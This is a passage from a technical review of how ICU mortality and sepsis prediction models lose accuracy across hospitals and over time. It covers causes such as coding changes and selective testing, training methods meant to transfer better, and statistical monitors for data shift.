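The number of training hospitals may reconcile these results. A model trained at one hospital learns that hospital's mix of patients and habits, which may be quite different at the next. Training at twenty or more hospitals exposes a model to many combinations, so a new hospital usually resembles one of them. It also makes the model less likely to rely on a local habit, because the habit fails to predict deaths at the other training hospitals. Similarly, in the work of Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, the model stopped relying on the reversed input once its relationship with the outcome differed between training regions.

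The regional results of Singh and colleagues support this explanation, but less strongly than the fall from −0.018 to −0.001 suggests, because the regional models also had three times as many training patients. Pooling also changed the test as well as the training, since a sample from a whole region mixes easy hospitals with hard ones. The median AUROC on new data hardly rose, although the variation shrank. The loss at a single hospital within the region could still be large, as it was at some hospitals in the study by Johnson, Pollard and Naumann. A cleaner experiment would train on the same number of patients from one, five and twenty hospitals, and test every model at the same individual hospitals.

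The explanation also implies that a hospital in another country, such as one in Amsterdam, may not resemble any of the eICU hospitals. Singh and colleagues point out that these all belong to one company's telehealth programme in one country.

### Which features differ between hospitals

To find the cause of the losses, Singh and colleagues first tested whether the data from each pair of hospitals could have come from the same distribution, and found significant differences in every pair. They then used the Fast Causal Inference algorithm to infer which variables could influence others, based on which remain correlated after accounting for other variables.

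In the resulting diagram, moving to another hospital directly changes the distributions of age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory values. The other inputs change only because these do. Region, number of beds and teaching status explained only part of the variation between hospitals. Race was directly linked to nine inputs, four of which also varied between hospitals. The team suggests that a relationship between measurements and death learned at one hospital may therefore not hold for the same racial group elsewhere. They treat race as a stand-in for differences in health risks and in care, which eICU does not record.

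These findings identify differences in the data but not which of them reduce a model's performance. The size of the overall shift between two hospitals was only weakly correlated with the loss of performance.

### Dividing a loss among its causes

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, propose a way to measure how much each shift contributes to a rise in a model's error. The method divides the rise among the parts of the data that may have changed, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds.

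In the earlier example of frail nursing-home patients, the share of older patients rises from 30% to 60%, and the model's error rate among them rises from 25% to 35%, while its error rate among younger patients stays at 10%. The age mix and the risk at a given age have both changed, so there are four combinations of old and new values.

| Age mix | Risk at a given age | Total error |
|---|---|---|
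| Source | Source | 14.5% |
| Target | Source | 19.0% |
| Source | Target | 17.5% |
| Target | Target | 25.0% |

The change in age mix adds 4.5 percentage points if it comes first and 7.5 if it comes second, because the extra older patients are then the frail ones. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value averages the two, giving 6 points. The change in frailty adds 3 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, for an average of 4.5. The two shares add up to the full rise of 10.5 points.

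With real records the method has three steps.

1. The researchers draw a diagram of which variables influence which. It splits the joint distribution into separate factors, such as the distribution of ages, or the distribution of vital signs among patients of a given age and background.
2. For every possible set of factors S, they estimate the model's error in a mixed population where the factors in S follow the target and all others follow the source. No such patients exist, so they give source patients importance weights, each of which is a product of ratios, one for each factor in S.
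3. They calculate the share of each factor d as the average, over every order in which the factors could change, of

error(S with d added) − error(S)

where S contains the factors that changed before d.

With six factors there are 64 mixed populations. A factor gets a share of zero if it has not changed or has no effect on the model's error, and a negative share if it improves performance. The method needs outcomes from the target hospital to measure a change in the risk at given inputs.

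In its eICU example, the paper tests a model trained on data from four large midwestern hospitals at four in the South. It measures error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival. Because the earlier regional study had found so little loss, the team increased the shift by thinning out the midwestern training data so that patients under 63 were five times as likely to be kept as older patients. The Brier score then rose by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

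The team next imagined a developer who responds to this result by collecting more data on older midwestern patients. Retraining the model on the expanded data improved its score in the South by 10.8% and reduced the loss by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on southern patients, of whom the developer had only 250.

The example confirms that the method can detect a cause the researchers planted. It does not measure how much age matters between real regions, because the researchers created part of the age difference. It also cannot confirm that 29.5% is the right share, because the real differences between the regions were still present and nobody knows their true effect. Tests with generated images of faces are more informative because the researchers controlled every change. In those tests, the method assigned the largest shares to an average of 72% to 100% of the factors they had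 changed, depending on how many they changed.

The answer also depends on the diagram. The same rise in error can come from a change in the inputs if they cause the outcome, or from a change in the outcome rate if the outcome causes them, and the data alone may not be enough to tell which is true. For eICU the team based its diagram on the work of Singh and colleagues, so any errors in that work would carry over. The method also assumes that the diagram contains every relevant variable. If frailty is missing from the records, the method will attribute its effect to another factor, most likely the risk of death for given inputs, and a hospital would know that something about its patients or care had changed without being able to identify it.

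### Outcomes that depend on a test

Hospitals know which patients died during their stay, but they learn of many other outcomes only if a doctor orders a test. Researchers call these selective labels. Suppose a model predicts raised troponin, and doctors test the 300 of every 1,000 patients they are most worried about. The model is wrong for 30% of the tested patients and would be wrong for 10% of the other 700. Its measured error rate is 30%, but its error rate across all 1,000 patients is 16%. If the hospital started to test everyone, the measured error rate would fall by almost half with no change in the patients or the model. If the model were instead more accurate for the tested patients than for the rest, the measured error rate would be too low.

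Ulichney and Coston examined this problem with four outcomes in eICU: low oxygen in arterial blood and high levels of troponin, creatine kinase (an enzyme that damaged muscle releases) or BNP (a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain). They trained models at hospital 208, whose patients are about average for the database in age and ethnicity. They then estimated the models' error at three other hospitals: 443, where patients are younger and more often African American; 199, where more patients are white; and 283, where patients are older.

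For BNP at hospitals 443 and 199, and for low oxygen at 199, the error among tested source patients was well below the estimate that corrected for both patient mix and selective testing. The estimate that corrected only for testing was also much lower than the combined estimate. A hospital that relied on either lower figure would expect a more accurate model than the combined method predicts. These comparisons show that the choice of correction matters, but without the missing test results they can't establish which estimate is right.

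The results were clearer when the researchers simulated outcomes, making older patients more likely to have the outcome and less likely to have the test. A method that corrected only for patient mix then overestimated the error at all three target hospitals, and the bias grew as testing became more selective. A method that corrected only for testing was accurate at hospital 208 but not at the others. In a separate simulation, an unrecorded factor, like a doctor's impression at the bedside, influenced both the decision to test and the outcome. Every method became more biased as that factor grew stronger.

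### A new charting system in Boston

Comparisons over time are harder to make with public data because MIMIC omits the true dates. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained special permission to use the true year of each stay in MIMIC-III. This let them study what happened when the Boston hospital replaced its CareVue charting system with MetaVision in 2008.

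The new system gave measurements new codes. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that takes these codes as inputs therefore loses heart rate for every patient in 2008 and receives a variable it was not trained on. The team compared these "raw" inputs with a version that used clinical knowledge to group 181 codes into 68 concepts, so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate.

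They trained four kinds of model to predict death in intensive care using data from the first 24 hours. For each year from 2003 onward, they trained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. The table shows each model's average AUROC over the years and its largest fall from the first test year to any later one. The last two models are neural networks that process measurements in sequence.

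| | Average, raw codes | Average, grouped | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost 0.29 with raw codes and 0.06 with grouped ones. The patients and years were the same, so most of the larger loss came from the codes rather than from changes in the patients or their care. Most models did not recover quickly with yearly retraining, presumably because the old records still far outnumbered the new ones. GRU-D began to improve only after about two years of new data.

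Researchers who harmonise databases group codes in much the same way, so this effect should account for little of the loss in performance they report between eICU and MIMIC-IV. A hospital that changes its software without updating the mapping could experience the full effect.

The usual way of testing a model would have hidden this problem, because most researchers assign patients to the training and test sets at random. The model then trains on patients from every year, including years whose data would not yet exist if the model were in use. With raw codes, the random forest scored 0.82 in such a test but averaged 0.76 when Nestor and colleagues tested it on later years. With grouped codes, the two scores were almost equal. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) checked the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health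 and found that none took time into account in its tests.

The three-year periods in MIMIC-IV make such tests easier. Uddin and colleagues trained on patients from the periods between 2008 and 2016 and tested on those from 2017 to 2022. But the periods are approximate, since an admission can fall in a neighbouring year, and MIMIC-IV leaves out the CareVue records. Researchers can include these records by treating the older part of MIMIC-III as a separate database, as *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) does. However, this older data differs from MIMIC-IV in period and patients as well as charting system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the charting software.

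Models do not always perform worse on later patients. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) takes a mortality model trained on MIMIC-III and tests it on MIMIC-IV patients from 2014 to 2019, none of whom are in MIMIC-III. The two databases shared 132 of the model's 135 variables. The AUROC was 0.861 on MIMIC-III and 0.864 on the later patients. There was no model trained on the later patients for comparison, so easier cases could be hiding a small loss, but nothing like the collapse of 2008 occurred. Seidi, Roy and Das (2026) report in *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* that routinely charted vital signs in MIMIC-IV did drift between admission periods.

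### New diagnosis codes and later cultures

In October 2015 the Boston hospital switched its international disease codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10. In *AI Gone Astray*, part of an investigation with the news outlet STAT, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) studied how the switch affected sepsis prediction, to learn how two commercial products, one from Epic and one from Dascena, might age. Neither company publishes its model, so the team built its own from the inputs that the companies had disclosed. The results therefore do not measure the accuracy of the commercial models, and they do not account for any retraining that a hospital might do.

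The Dascena-like models used six vital signs and age. The Epic-like models used more than 40 kinds of input, including laboratory results, medication and chronic illnesses identified by diagnosis codes. The team trained each model on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008 to 2010 to predict sepsis six hours ahead, then tested it on each period. The table gives the AUROC.

| | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
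|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dascena-like, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena-like, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |
| Epic-like, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic-like, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic-like without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic-like without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

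Over the whole period, the Epic-like models lost 0.08 and 0.20, and the Dascena-like models lost 0.02 and 0.05. The Epic-like neural network ended up little better than guessing. Its training data contained only ICD-9 codes, so it could not use the new codes for the same illnesses after the change. Without diagnosis codes as inputs, it lost 0.045 instead of 0.20. In a test that mixed all the years, removing the codes lowered its score only from 0.787 to 0.783, so including them had added a large risk for very little benefit.

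The coding change was a major cause of the decline only in the Epic-like neural network, although the paper says this of the Epic-like models in general. The Epic-like logistic regression lost 0.08 with or without the diagnosis codes. All six models, including the four that used no diagnosis codes, also lost between 0.02 and 0.06 from the third period to the last, so something other than the coding must also have changed.

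One candidate is the definition of the outcome, because under Sepsis-3 the time of onset depends partly on when staff take cultures. Yang and colleagues found that in later years staff took fewer cultures in the first ten hours of a stay, with most of the drop during the day. Screening samples for MRSA, a resistant bacterium, fell by 86% between the first and last periods, and blood cultures by 16%. Antibiotic use did not change much. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. Clinicians told the team that the hospital's recent mergers and partnerships might have brought in different patients and changed its practices. If patients still fell ill at the same hour and only the cultures came later, a model that recognised sepsis on time would now appear to be wrong.

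## Experiments on training models that transfer better

Models trained to work better at other hospitals leave fewer failures for monitoring to catch later. Researchers have tried pooling databases, penalising patterns that differ between hospitals, training much larger models and keeping models simple. Each approach has helped in some experiments, but none has removed the loss of performance at other hospitals.

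### Pooling databases

The simplest approach is to combine several databases and train as usual, minimising the average error over all patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues compared this with five algorithms that also use information about which database each patient came from, and favour relationships that hold in more than one database.

- CORAL makes the network's internal summaries of patients have similar correlations in every database.
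- VREx penalises differences in error between databases.
- Fishr penalises differences in the variance of the gradients, the signals that adjust the network during training.
- MLDG repeatedly sets some of the training databases aside and favours adjustments that also help there.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to the database where the network is doing worst.

The table shows the AUROC for kidney injury. Each model trained on the three databases other than the target.

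| | AmsterdamUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| Fishr | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.696 |
| MLDG | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.825 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

On HiRID, VREx recovered half of the performance that the pooled model had lost compared with a local one, but on eICU it lowered the AUROC by almost 0.15. A hospital would need outcomes from its own patients to know whether VREx would help, and with enough outcomes it could retrain the model instead.

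GroupDRO was the only algorithm that never did significantly worse than ordinary training. It did significantly better in two of twelve comparisons across the three outcomes, and its largest gain was 0.015. The team counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant, so about one comparison in twelve would appear significant by chance.

Models trained on ordinary pooled data did roughly as well as the best model trained on a single database. That is useful because a hospital can't tell in advance which database would suit it best. But pooled models generally did worse than local ones, and because they often overestimated risk, the hospital would have to recalibrate them.

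### Anchor regression

Londschien and colleagues had more success with anchor regression, a method based on cause and effect. It favours stable relationships over those that vary with local practice, such as the link between vasopressors and death in the earlier example. A model that relies on that link will overestimate risk at hospitals that start the drugs early and underestimate it at hospitals that start them late. Anchor regression penalises such differences in average error between databases.

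Let y be the quantity to predict, such as a patient's lactate in four hours, X the inputs and β the weights that the model gives them. For each database e, let n be the number of observations and r the average of the errors y − Xβ, with positive and negative errors allowed to cancel. Anchor regression chooses the β that minimises

Σ over databases [ Σ over observations (y − Xβ)² + (γ − 1) n r² ]

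With γ = 1 the penalty disappears, leaving ordinary regression. A larger γ somewhat lowers the model's accuracy on the training data but keeps its average error close to zero in every database. In this invented example, two databases have 100 observations each.

| | Total squared error | Average error in each database | Total with penalty, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | +0.3 and −0.3 | 254 |
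| Model B | 210 | +0.1 and −0.1 | 216 |

Ordinary regression selects model A, and anchor regression selects model B. For linear models, anchor regression is guaranteed to have the lowest worst-case error at new hospitals that differ in the same directions as the training databases do, but more strongly. The parameter γ sets how much more strongly. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of difference that are absent from the training databases.

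The team tested the linear method, and a version built on boosted decision trees, on nine databases with 400,000 patients. Before testing, they named three databases as the most dissimilar: a group of Chicago hospitals, a Chinese children's hospital, and the Zigong database of patients with suspected infection. In the main experiments, they used these three only as targets. When the target was one of the other six, they trained on the remaining five.

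For predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the tree version reduced the squared error by about 1% at four targets and 3% at the children's hospital. For predicting acute kidney injury, it increased the area under the precision-recall curve by about 1% at some targets and 4% at the children's hospital. These improvements were much smaller than the differences in error between databases.

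To judge whether such gains matter, the team counted how many local patients a model trained only on the target's data would need to match the imported one. The penalty roughly doubled that number at some targets, including the older MIMIC-III records. At the children's hospital, where the percentage gains were largest, fewer than 100 local patients were enough even with the penalty, so the improvement there had little practical value.

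Choosing γ is difficult. The team left out one training database at a time and picked the value that worked best on the omitted databases, usually between 1 and 4. That is too low for the most dissimilar hospitals, so the largest gains show what a well-chosen γ could achieve, and a hospital might not get them.

These results conflict less with those of Rockenschaub and colleagues than they seem to. An improvement of 1% would be hard to see in AUROCs whose standard errors reached 0.01 or more. AUROC also does not change when an error shifts every prediction in a database by the same amount, and this is the kind of error the anchor penalty reduces. The precision-recall gains suggest that ranking improved somewhat too. Londschien and colleagues also had five or six training databases instead of three, which gives an algorithm more examples of how hospitals differ.

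### Building in known drug effects

Developers can also supply the stable relationships themselves. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* describes PhysioWorld, which forecasts a patient's vital signs under a given course of treatment. It makes each forecast twice, once with the recorded drug doses and once with the doses set to zero, and uses the difference as its estimate of the drugs' effects.

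The program then checks this estimate against 70 rules from pharmacology, which give the direction of effect for 28 drugs. For example, if a vasopressor is estimated to lower blood pressure by 4 mmHg, the program replaces the effect with zero. This error can arise because patients whose pressure is falling get more of the drug. The program would keep an estimated rise of 6 mmHg, because the rules specify only the direction of the effect and its size comes from the data.

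When patients or treatment differed from the training data, PhysioWorld's error was 8% to 12% lower than the best competing method's. Reversing its rules made it worse than having no rules, and rules estimated from the training records gave almost no benefit. The gain therefore came from knowledge that the model could not easily learn from the records. Changes in how intensively doctors used drugs reduced the accuracy of every purely data-driven model in the comparison more than any change in the patients did. However, the experiments tested forecasts of vital signs, and a better forecast of blood pressure might not improve a prediction of sepsis or death.

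### How many local patients outside data are worth

Most hospitals have at least some records of their own. Londschien and colleagues drew samples of target patients, starting with 25, and compared an unchanged imported model, the same model refitted on the sample, and a model trained only on the sample. For linear models, refitting means minimising

Σ (y − Xβ)² + α‖β − β_source‖²

over the local patients. The second term is the squared distance between the new weights and the imported ones. A large α keeps the model close to the original, and a small one lets the local data dominate. For tree models, refitting keeps the question at each branch (whether lactate is above 2, for example) and updates only the predictions at the ends of the branches.

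The best choice depends on how many local patients there are:

1. With very few, the hospital should use the imported model unchanged, because refitting adds more noise than information.
2. With more, it should refit the imported model.
3. With about 10,000 to 50,000, it should train on local data alone, because outside data no longer help.

A model trained only on local data overtakes an unchanged imported model earlier, at about 1,500 to 15,000 patients, but refitting still beats both at that point. This fits the earlier result of Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, whose local model still performed worse than an imported one with 2,400 patients.

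The ranges apply to five of the six main databases. Outside data helped much less for the sixth, from Salzburg, and for the three most dissimilar targets. At the children's hospital, they helped predict lactate or creatinine only about as much as data from 100 local patients would.

Few hospitals can reach the upper figures quickly. MIMIC-IV gained about 4,400 intensive-care patients a year, so a hospital as busy as its source hospital in Boston would need more than two years to collect 10,000 and more than eleven to collect 50,000. By then its oldest records might not reflect its current practice.

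Refitting does not suit every outcome equally. Pardo and colleagues recommend it for mortality but prefer local training for discharge.

### Larger pretrained models

A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then applied to many tasks. Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, trained one called ICareFM on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China, with more than a billion measurements. It learns to predict the time until an event occurs, using training targets taken from the records themselves, so it can also make predictions for tasks that were not part of its training. The paper reports that ICareFM consistently outperformed conventional models and other foundation models, in tests that included unseen hospitals.

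Adding more data from other hospitals brings diminishing returns. Burger and colleagues found what Londschien and colleagues call a square-root scaling law, in which quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. If 650,000 outside stays were as useful as 5,000 local patients, it would take 2.6 million outside stays to match 10,000 local patients.

Londschien and colleagues report that ICareFM performed about as well at new hospitals as a model trained on several thousand local patients, and that their own boosted trees did similarly well. The comparison is reasonable because the two projects share data and several researchers, and it shows no clear advantage for ICareFM, the larger model.

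A later test looks more favourable. An adapted ICareFM outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays at the Robert Bosch hospital in Stuttgart, according to a talk abstract from CAIM (2026), a centre for medical AI in Vienna. Outside data had stopped helping the boosted trees at fewer local stays than that. But the adapted model had also learned from Stuttgart patients, so the result does not show how well ICareFM would perform at a hospital before learning from its patients. The abstract gives no scores, and the speaker, Moritz Fuchs, is one of ICareFM's developers.

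Other studies also adapt pretrained models before testing them. Jang (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, fine-tuned one model for 18 prediction tasks. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) describes a model pretrained on eICU and MIMIC-IV and fine-tuned on MIMIC-III to predict death. This model outperformed those trained from scratch, particularly with fewer than 5,000 training examples. MIMIC-III comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV, so this was an easier test than testing the model at a new hospital.

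The choice of pretraining data matters too. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, a model pretrained at Stanford did better on MIMIC patients than one pretrained at a Toronto children's hospital, and did better on the Toronto patients than one pretrained on MIMIC. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the amount of Stanford data from the effect of the kind of patients in it.

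#### Turning records into text

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?*, tried to make the inputs portable instead of the model. A language model reads 48 hours of measurements and writes a short summary, like the notes doctors exchange at a change of shift. A second language model turns the summary into a fixed-length list of numbers, which an ordinary prediction model takes as input. The researchers trained only the prediction model. They hoped the summaries would hide differences in units, variable names and measurement frequency.

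The table compares this method, Record2Vec, with three others for predicting death at a hospital system called PPICU. TSDE is a network pretrained on the training database, and TimesFM is a general forecasting model.

| AUROC at PPICU | Trained at PPICU | Trained on MIMIC-IV | Trained on HiRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly values, gaps filled with the last one | 0.868 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TSDE | 0.890 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
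| TimesFM | 0.658 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Record2Vec | 0.890 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Record2Vec performed best after transfer but lost 0.17 compared with local training. TimesFM lost almost nothing, but only because it already performed poorly when trained locally.

The conventional methods look worse here than they should. Rockenschaub and colleagues' pooled models, which also used numerical inputs, predicted deaths in unseen databases with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.83. The conventional methods' scores of exactly 0.50 in this experiment suggest that the numerical inputs did not match between hospitals, whose records had 60, 64 and 75 variables. When the researchers used the same inputs to forecast measurements, filling gaps with averages, a model from MIMIC-IV had more than 170 times the error of a local model at PPICU. The experiment therefore shows that text can work as an input when records are badly matched,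 but not that it works better than careful harmonisation.

### Simpler models

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compares six kinds of model on patients from a university hospital in Dresden and from MIMIC-IV. All six used the same 28 inputs, such as vital signs and laboratory results, but no data on drugs or reasons for admission. The table shows the smallest and largest falls in AUROC when a model trained at one hospital was tested at the other.

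| | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Dresden to Boston | 0.065 (logistic regression) | 0.115 (neural network) |
| Death, Boston to Dresden | 0.061 (logistic regression) | 0.102 (neural network) |
| Stay of a week or more, Dresden to Boston | 0.008 (logistic regression) | 0.089 (neural network) |
| Stay of a week or more, Boston to Dresden | 0.150 (logistic regression) | 0.201 (boosted trees) |
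| Readmission within 72 hours, Dresden to Boston | 0.012 (decision tree) | 0.096 (neural network) |
| Readmission within 72 hours, Boston to Dresden | 0.043 (logistic regression) | 0.092 (boosted trees) |

The drop in a model's score at a new hospital is a flawed measure of transfer, because a model that scores poorly at its home hospital has less room to drop. But the simpler models also scored highest on the new hospital's patients. In both directions, the best transferred model for predicting death was the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input, and the best for predicting long stays was logistic regression. The neural network and the boosted trees never scored highest at the new hospital, although the boosted trees were often the best models at their home hospital.

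Some inputs had opposite relationships with the risk of death in the two hospitals. A low oxygen setting goes with a lower risk in Dresden and a higher risk in Boston, apparently because Dresden records room air as 21% oxygen for patients who are not on a ventilator. The relationship also reversed for albumin, a blood protein, even though its values were distributed similarly in both hospitals, so comparing the inputs alone would have missed the problem. Simple and complex models learned the same reversed relationships, so these inputs don't explain why complex models lost more performance. The paper suggests that complex models also pick up subtler local patterns.

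Simple models also needed fewer local patients before training on local data alone worked better. The team trained each model on Dresden patients alone, then on the same patients plus 55,832 from MIMIC-IV. For predicting death, the local version began to outperform the combined version at about 500 Dresden patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for the explainable boosting machine and 4,250 for boosted trees.

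These numbers are far below the 10,000 to 50,000 that Londschien and colleagues found for most databases. Much of the gap is probably due to how the teams used outside data. In the Dresden experiment, 1,250 local patients made up only 2% of the combined training data, so Boston's patterns dominated. Refitting lets the hospital decide how much weight to give its own patients. Londschien and colleagues also used several outside databases instead of one and predicted different outcomes. Dresden may also be unusually different from Boston.

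The Dresden results also seem to contradict the case for large pretrained models, though both could be right. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* describes a study of 122,251 hospitalisations in Chicago and Boston, in which pretrained models lost less performance between sites than LightGBM, a form of boosted trees. Boosted trees also transferred badly in Dresden, so they may transfer worse than both simple models and pretrained ones. To find out which of those two transfers better, researchers would have to test pretrained models against logistic regression at the same new hospitals, with the same local patients available to both.

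All these methods rely on differences that already exist in the training data. None would have prepared a model for the new measurement codes that the Boston hospital adopted in 2008. Refitting could have helped only after the hospital had treated enough patients under the new system and learned their outcomes.

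## Tests of methods that detect shift across a group of patients

Better training reduces a model's errors at a new hospital but does not eliminate them, so the hospital still needs a way to notice when the model is failing. Some monitors compare the inputs or predictions for recent patients with those from the source hospital or an earlier period. Others compare predictions with patients' outcomes once those are known.

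The main experiments below used records from Toronto hospitals, medical images or ordinary photographs instead of eICU and MIMIC-IV. This may be partly because the public MIMIC-IV files hide the order in which patients arrived.

### Comparing inputs or predictions

A two-sample test estimates whether two groups of records could have come from the same distribution. One widely used version calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity score k, which is high for two records with close values:

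MMD² = average k within source + average k within target − 2 × average k between source and target

If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance alone could produce, the software pools all the records, splits them at random many times and recalculates the MMD for each split. If 1% of the random splits give a value at least as high as the original, the p-value is 0.01.

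Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a monitor on this test. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their neural network took 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports. Each day it predicted whether the patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor works as follows:

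1. The team trains the network on source patients.
2. They run it on other source patients and on target patients, and keep only the predicted risks. This condenses several days of measurements into very few numbers per patient.
3. They compare the two sets of risks using MMD.
4. They repeat the test with larger and larger target samples to see how many patients it needs. To follow changes over time, they instead use a 14-day window that moves forward one day at a time.

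They chose this design because it performed best on artificial shifts, which they made by adding noise to the records or swapping inputs. The table shows the results of applying it to real differences.

| Difference tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Sex | No shift |
| Age under 65 | Shift, larger in younger groups |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute-care institution | Shift |
| Academic hospitals to community hospitals | No shift |
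| Community hospitals to academic hospitals | Shift |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No shift |
| Fewer BNP and D-dimer tests at one hospital | Shift |
| COVID-19 pandemic, whole period | No shift |
| COVID-19 pandemic, 14-day windows | Shift in April 2020 |

The result for hospital type depends on which group is the source, because the model that predicts the risks is trained on that group. The troponin result illustrates an advantage of testing predictions instead of inputs. If a new laboratory method changes the input but hardly changes the model's predictions, the monitor raises no alarm. The disadvantage is that it also raises no alarm when individual predictions become wrong but the overall spread of predicted risks stays the same.

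The team called the detected shifts harmful because they later checked patient outcomes, which were not available to the monitor, and found that performance had fallen. For example, when a model was moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or older. Among younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. A single alarm could not have distinguished these effects. When BNP and D-dimer testing dropped, AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. The paper gives conflicting years for the two changes in testing.

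#### Why these tests also detect benign shifts

A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the effect of that difference on patients. Suppose a model gives alerts for 10% of patients at the source hospital and 11% at the target. A test at the 5% level would detect this difference just over 10% of the time with 200 target patients, and 80% of the time with about 5,700. The same difference, which may be harmless, would probably trigger an alarm at a large hospital but not at a small one.

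Testing more often produces more false alarms. Subasri and colleagues got their best results with a p-value threshold of 0.01. Even if nothing changed, a daily test at that threshold would produce an alarm on three or four days a year on average.

#### Retraining after an alarm

The same study tested two ways to recover lost performance. The first was to train across sites. Using data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 for both academic and community hospitals, but community hospitals gained slightly more (0.05) when the model had trained only on other community data. Fine-tuning on more community data steadily reduced performance at academic hospitals. This fits the Dresden experiment's earlier finding that a large amount of outside data can hurt performance when the outside hospital is too different.

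The second way was to retrain whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The team simulated this for March 2019 to August 2020 and found that it worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The best version tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time and retrained on the latest 60 days of data. Longer training periods caused the network to overfit or lose what it had learned.

The paper reports that, during the pandemic, retraining after an alarm raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is very unlikely to be right, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1.0, and the unchanged model would therefore have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet in the paper's tests on data from 2019 and 2020, the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the five diagnosis groups for which the text gives results. The true gain was probably much smaller. Retraining may still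 have helped, but the study does not provide a usable estimate of how much.

### Disagreement between models

A monitor can ignore more benign shifts if it looks only for changes that make the model's predictions doubtful. Disagreement monitors do this by checking how often models that all work well at the source give different predictions for the new patients.

Detectron, an early monitor of this kind from 2023, checked each new batch of patients by training extra models to disagree with the hospital's model on that batch while still agreeing with it on the original training data. The hospital therefore had to train new models for every check and keep the original training data, which privacy rules may forbid if the data came from elsewhere.

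D3M, the monitor that Nguyen and colleagues developed, avoids both requirements. It has three steps.

1. **Train.** The developers train a neural network whose last layer holds a probability distribution over its outputs instead of fixed values. Drawing from that distribution gives many slightly different sets of predictions. The average over the distribution is the prediction that doctors see.
2. **Calibrate.** They draw a batch of m source patients who were not in the training data. For each of 5,000 sets of predictions, they calculate the share of patients for whom it differs from the average prediction, and they record the largest share. They repeat this for 1,000 batches, which shows how much disagreement is normal.
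3. **Deploy.** The hospital collects m of its own patients and calculates the largest disagreement φ in the same way. The monitor raises an alarm if

φ ≥ the (1 − α) quantile of the 1,000 calibration values

With α = 0.05, the threshold is the value that only 5% of source batches reach. If the threshold were 12% and a new batch gave 15%, the monitor would raise an alarm.

The draws vary less than Detectron's specially trained models because only the last layer differs between them. To increase the variation, D3M chooses each prediction at random according to its probability, so a patient with a 20% risk of death counts as a predicted death in about a fifth of the draws. Disagreement therefore also rises when a batch contains more patients with predicted risks near 50%. The model will make more errors on such a batch, but its predicted risks may still be well calibrated.

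#### Heart disease at four centres

Nguyen and colleagues first tested D3M on shifts known to reduce accuracy. One test used a small public collection of heart disease records. They trained a model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and applied it to patients from Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm.

| Patients per batch | 10 | 20 | 50 |
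|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Classifier trained to tell source from target | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Two-sample test on model predictions | 13% | 22% | 46% |
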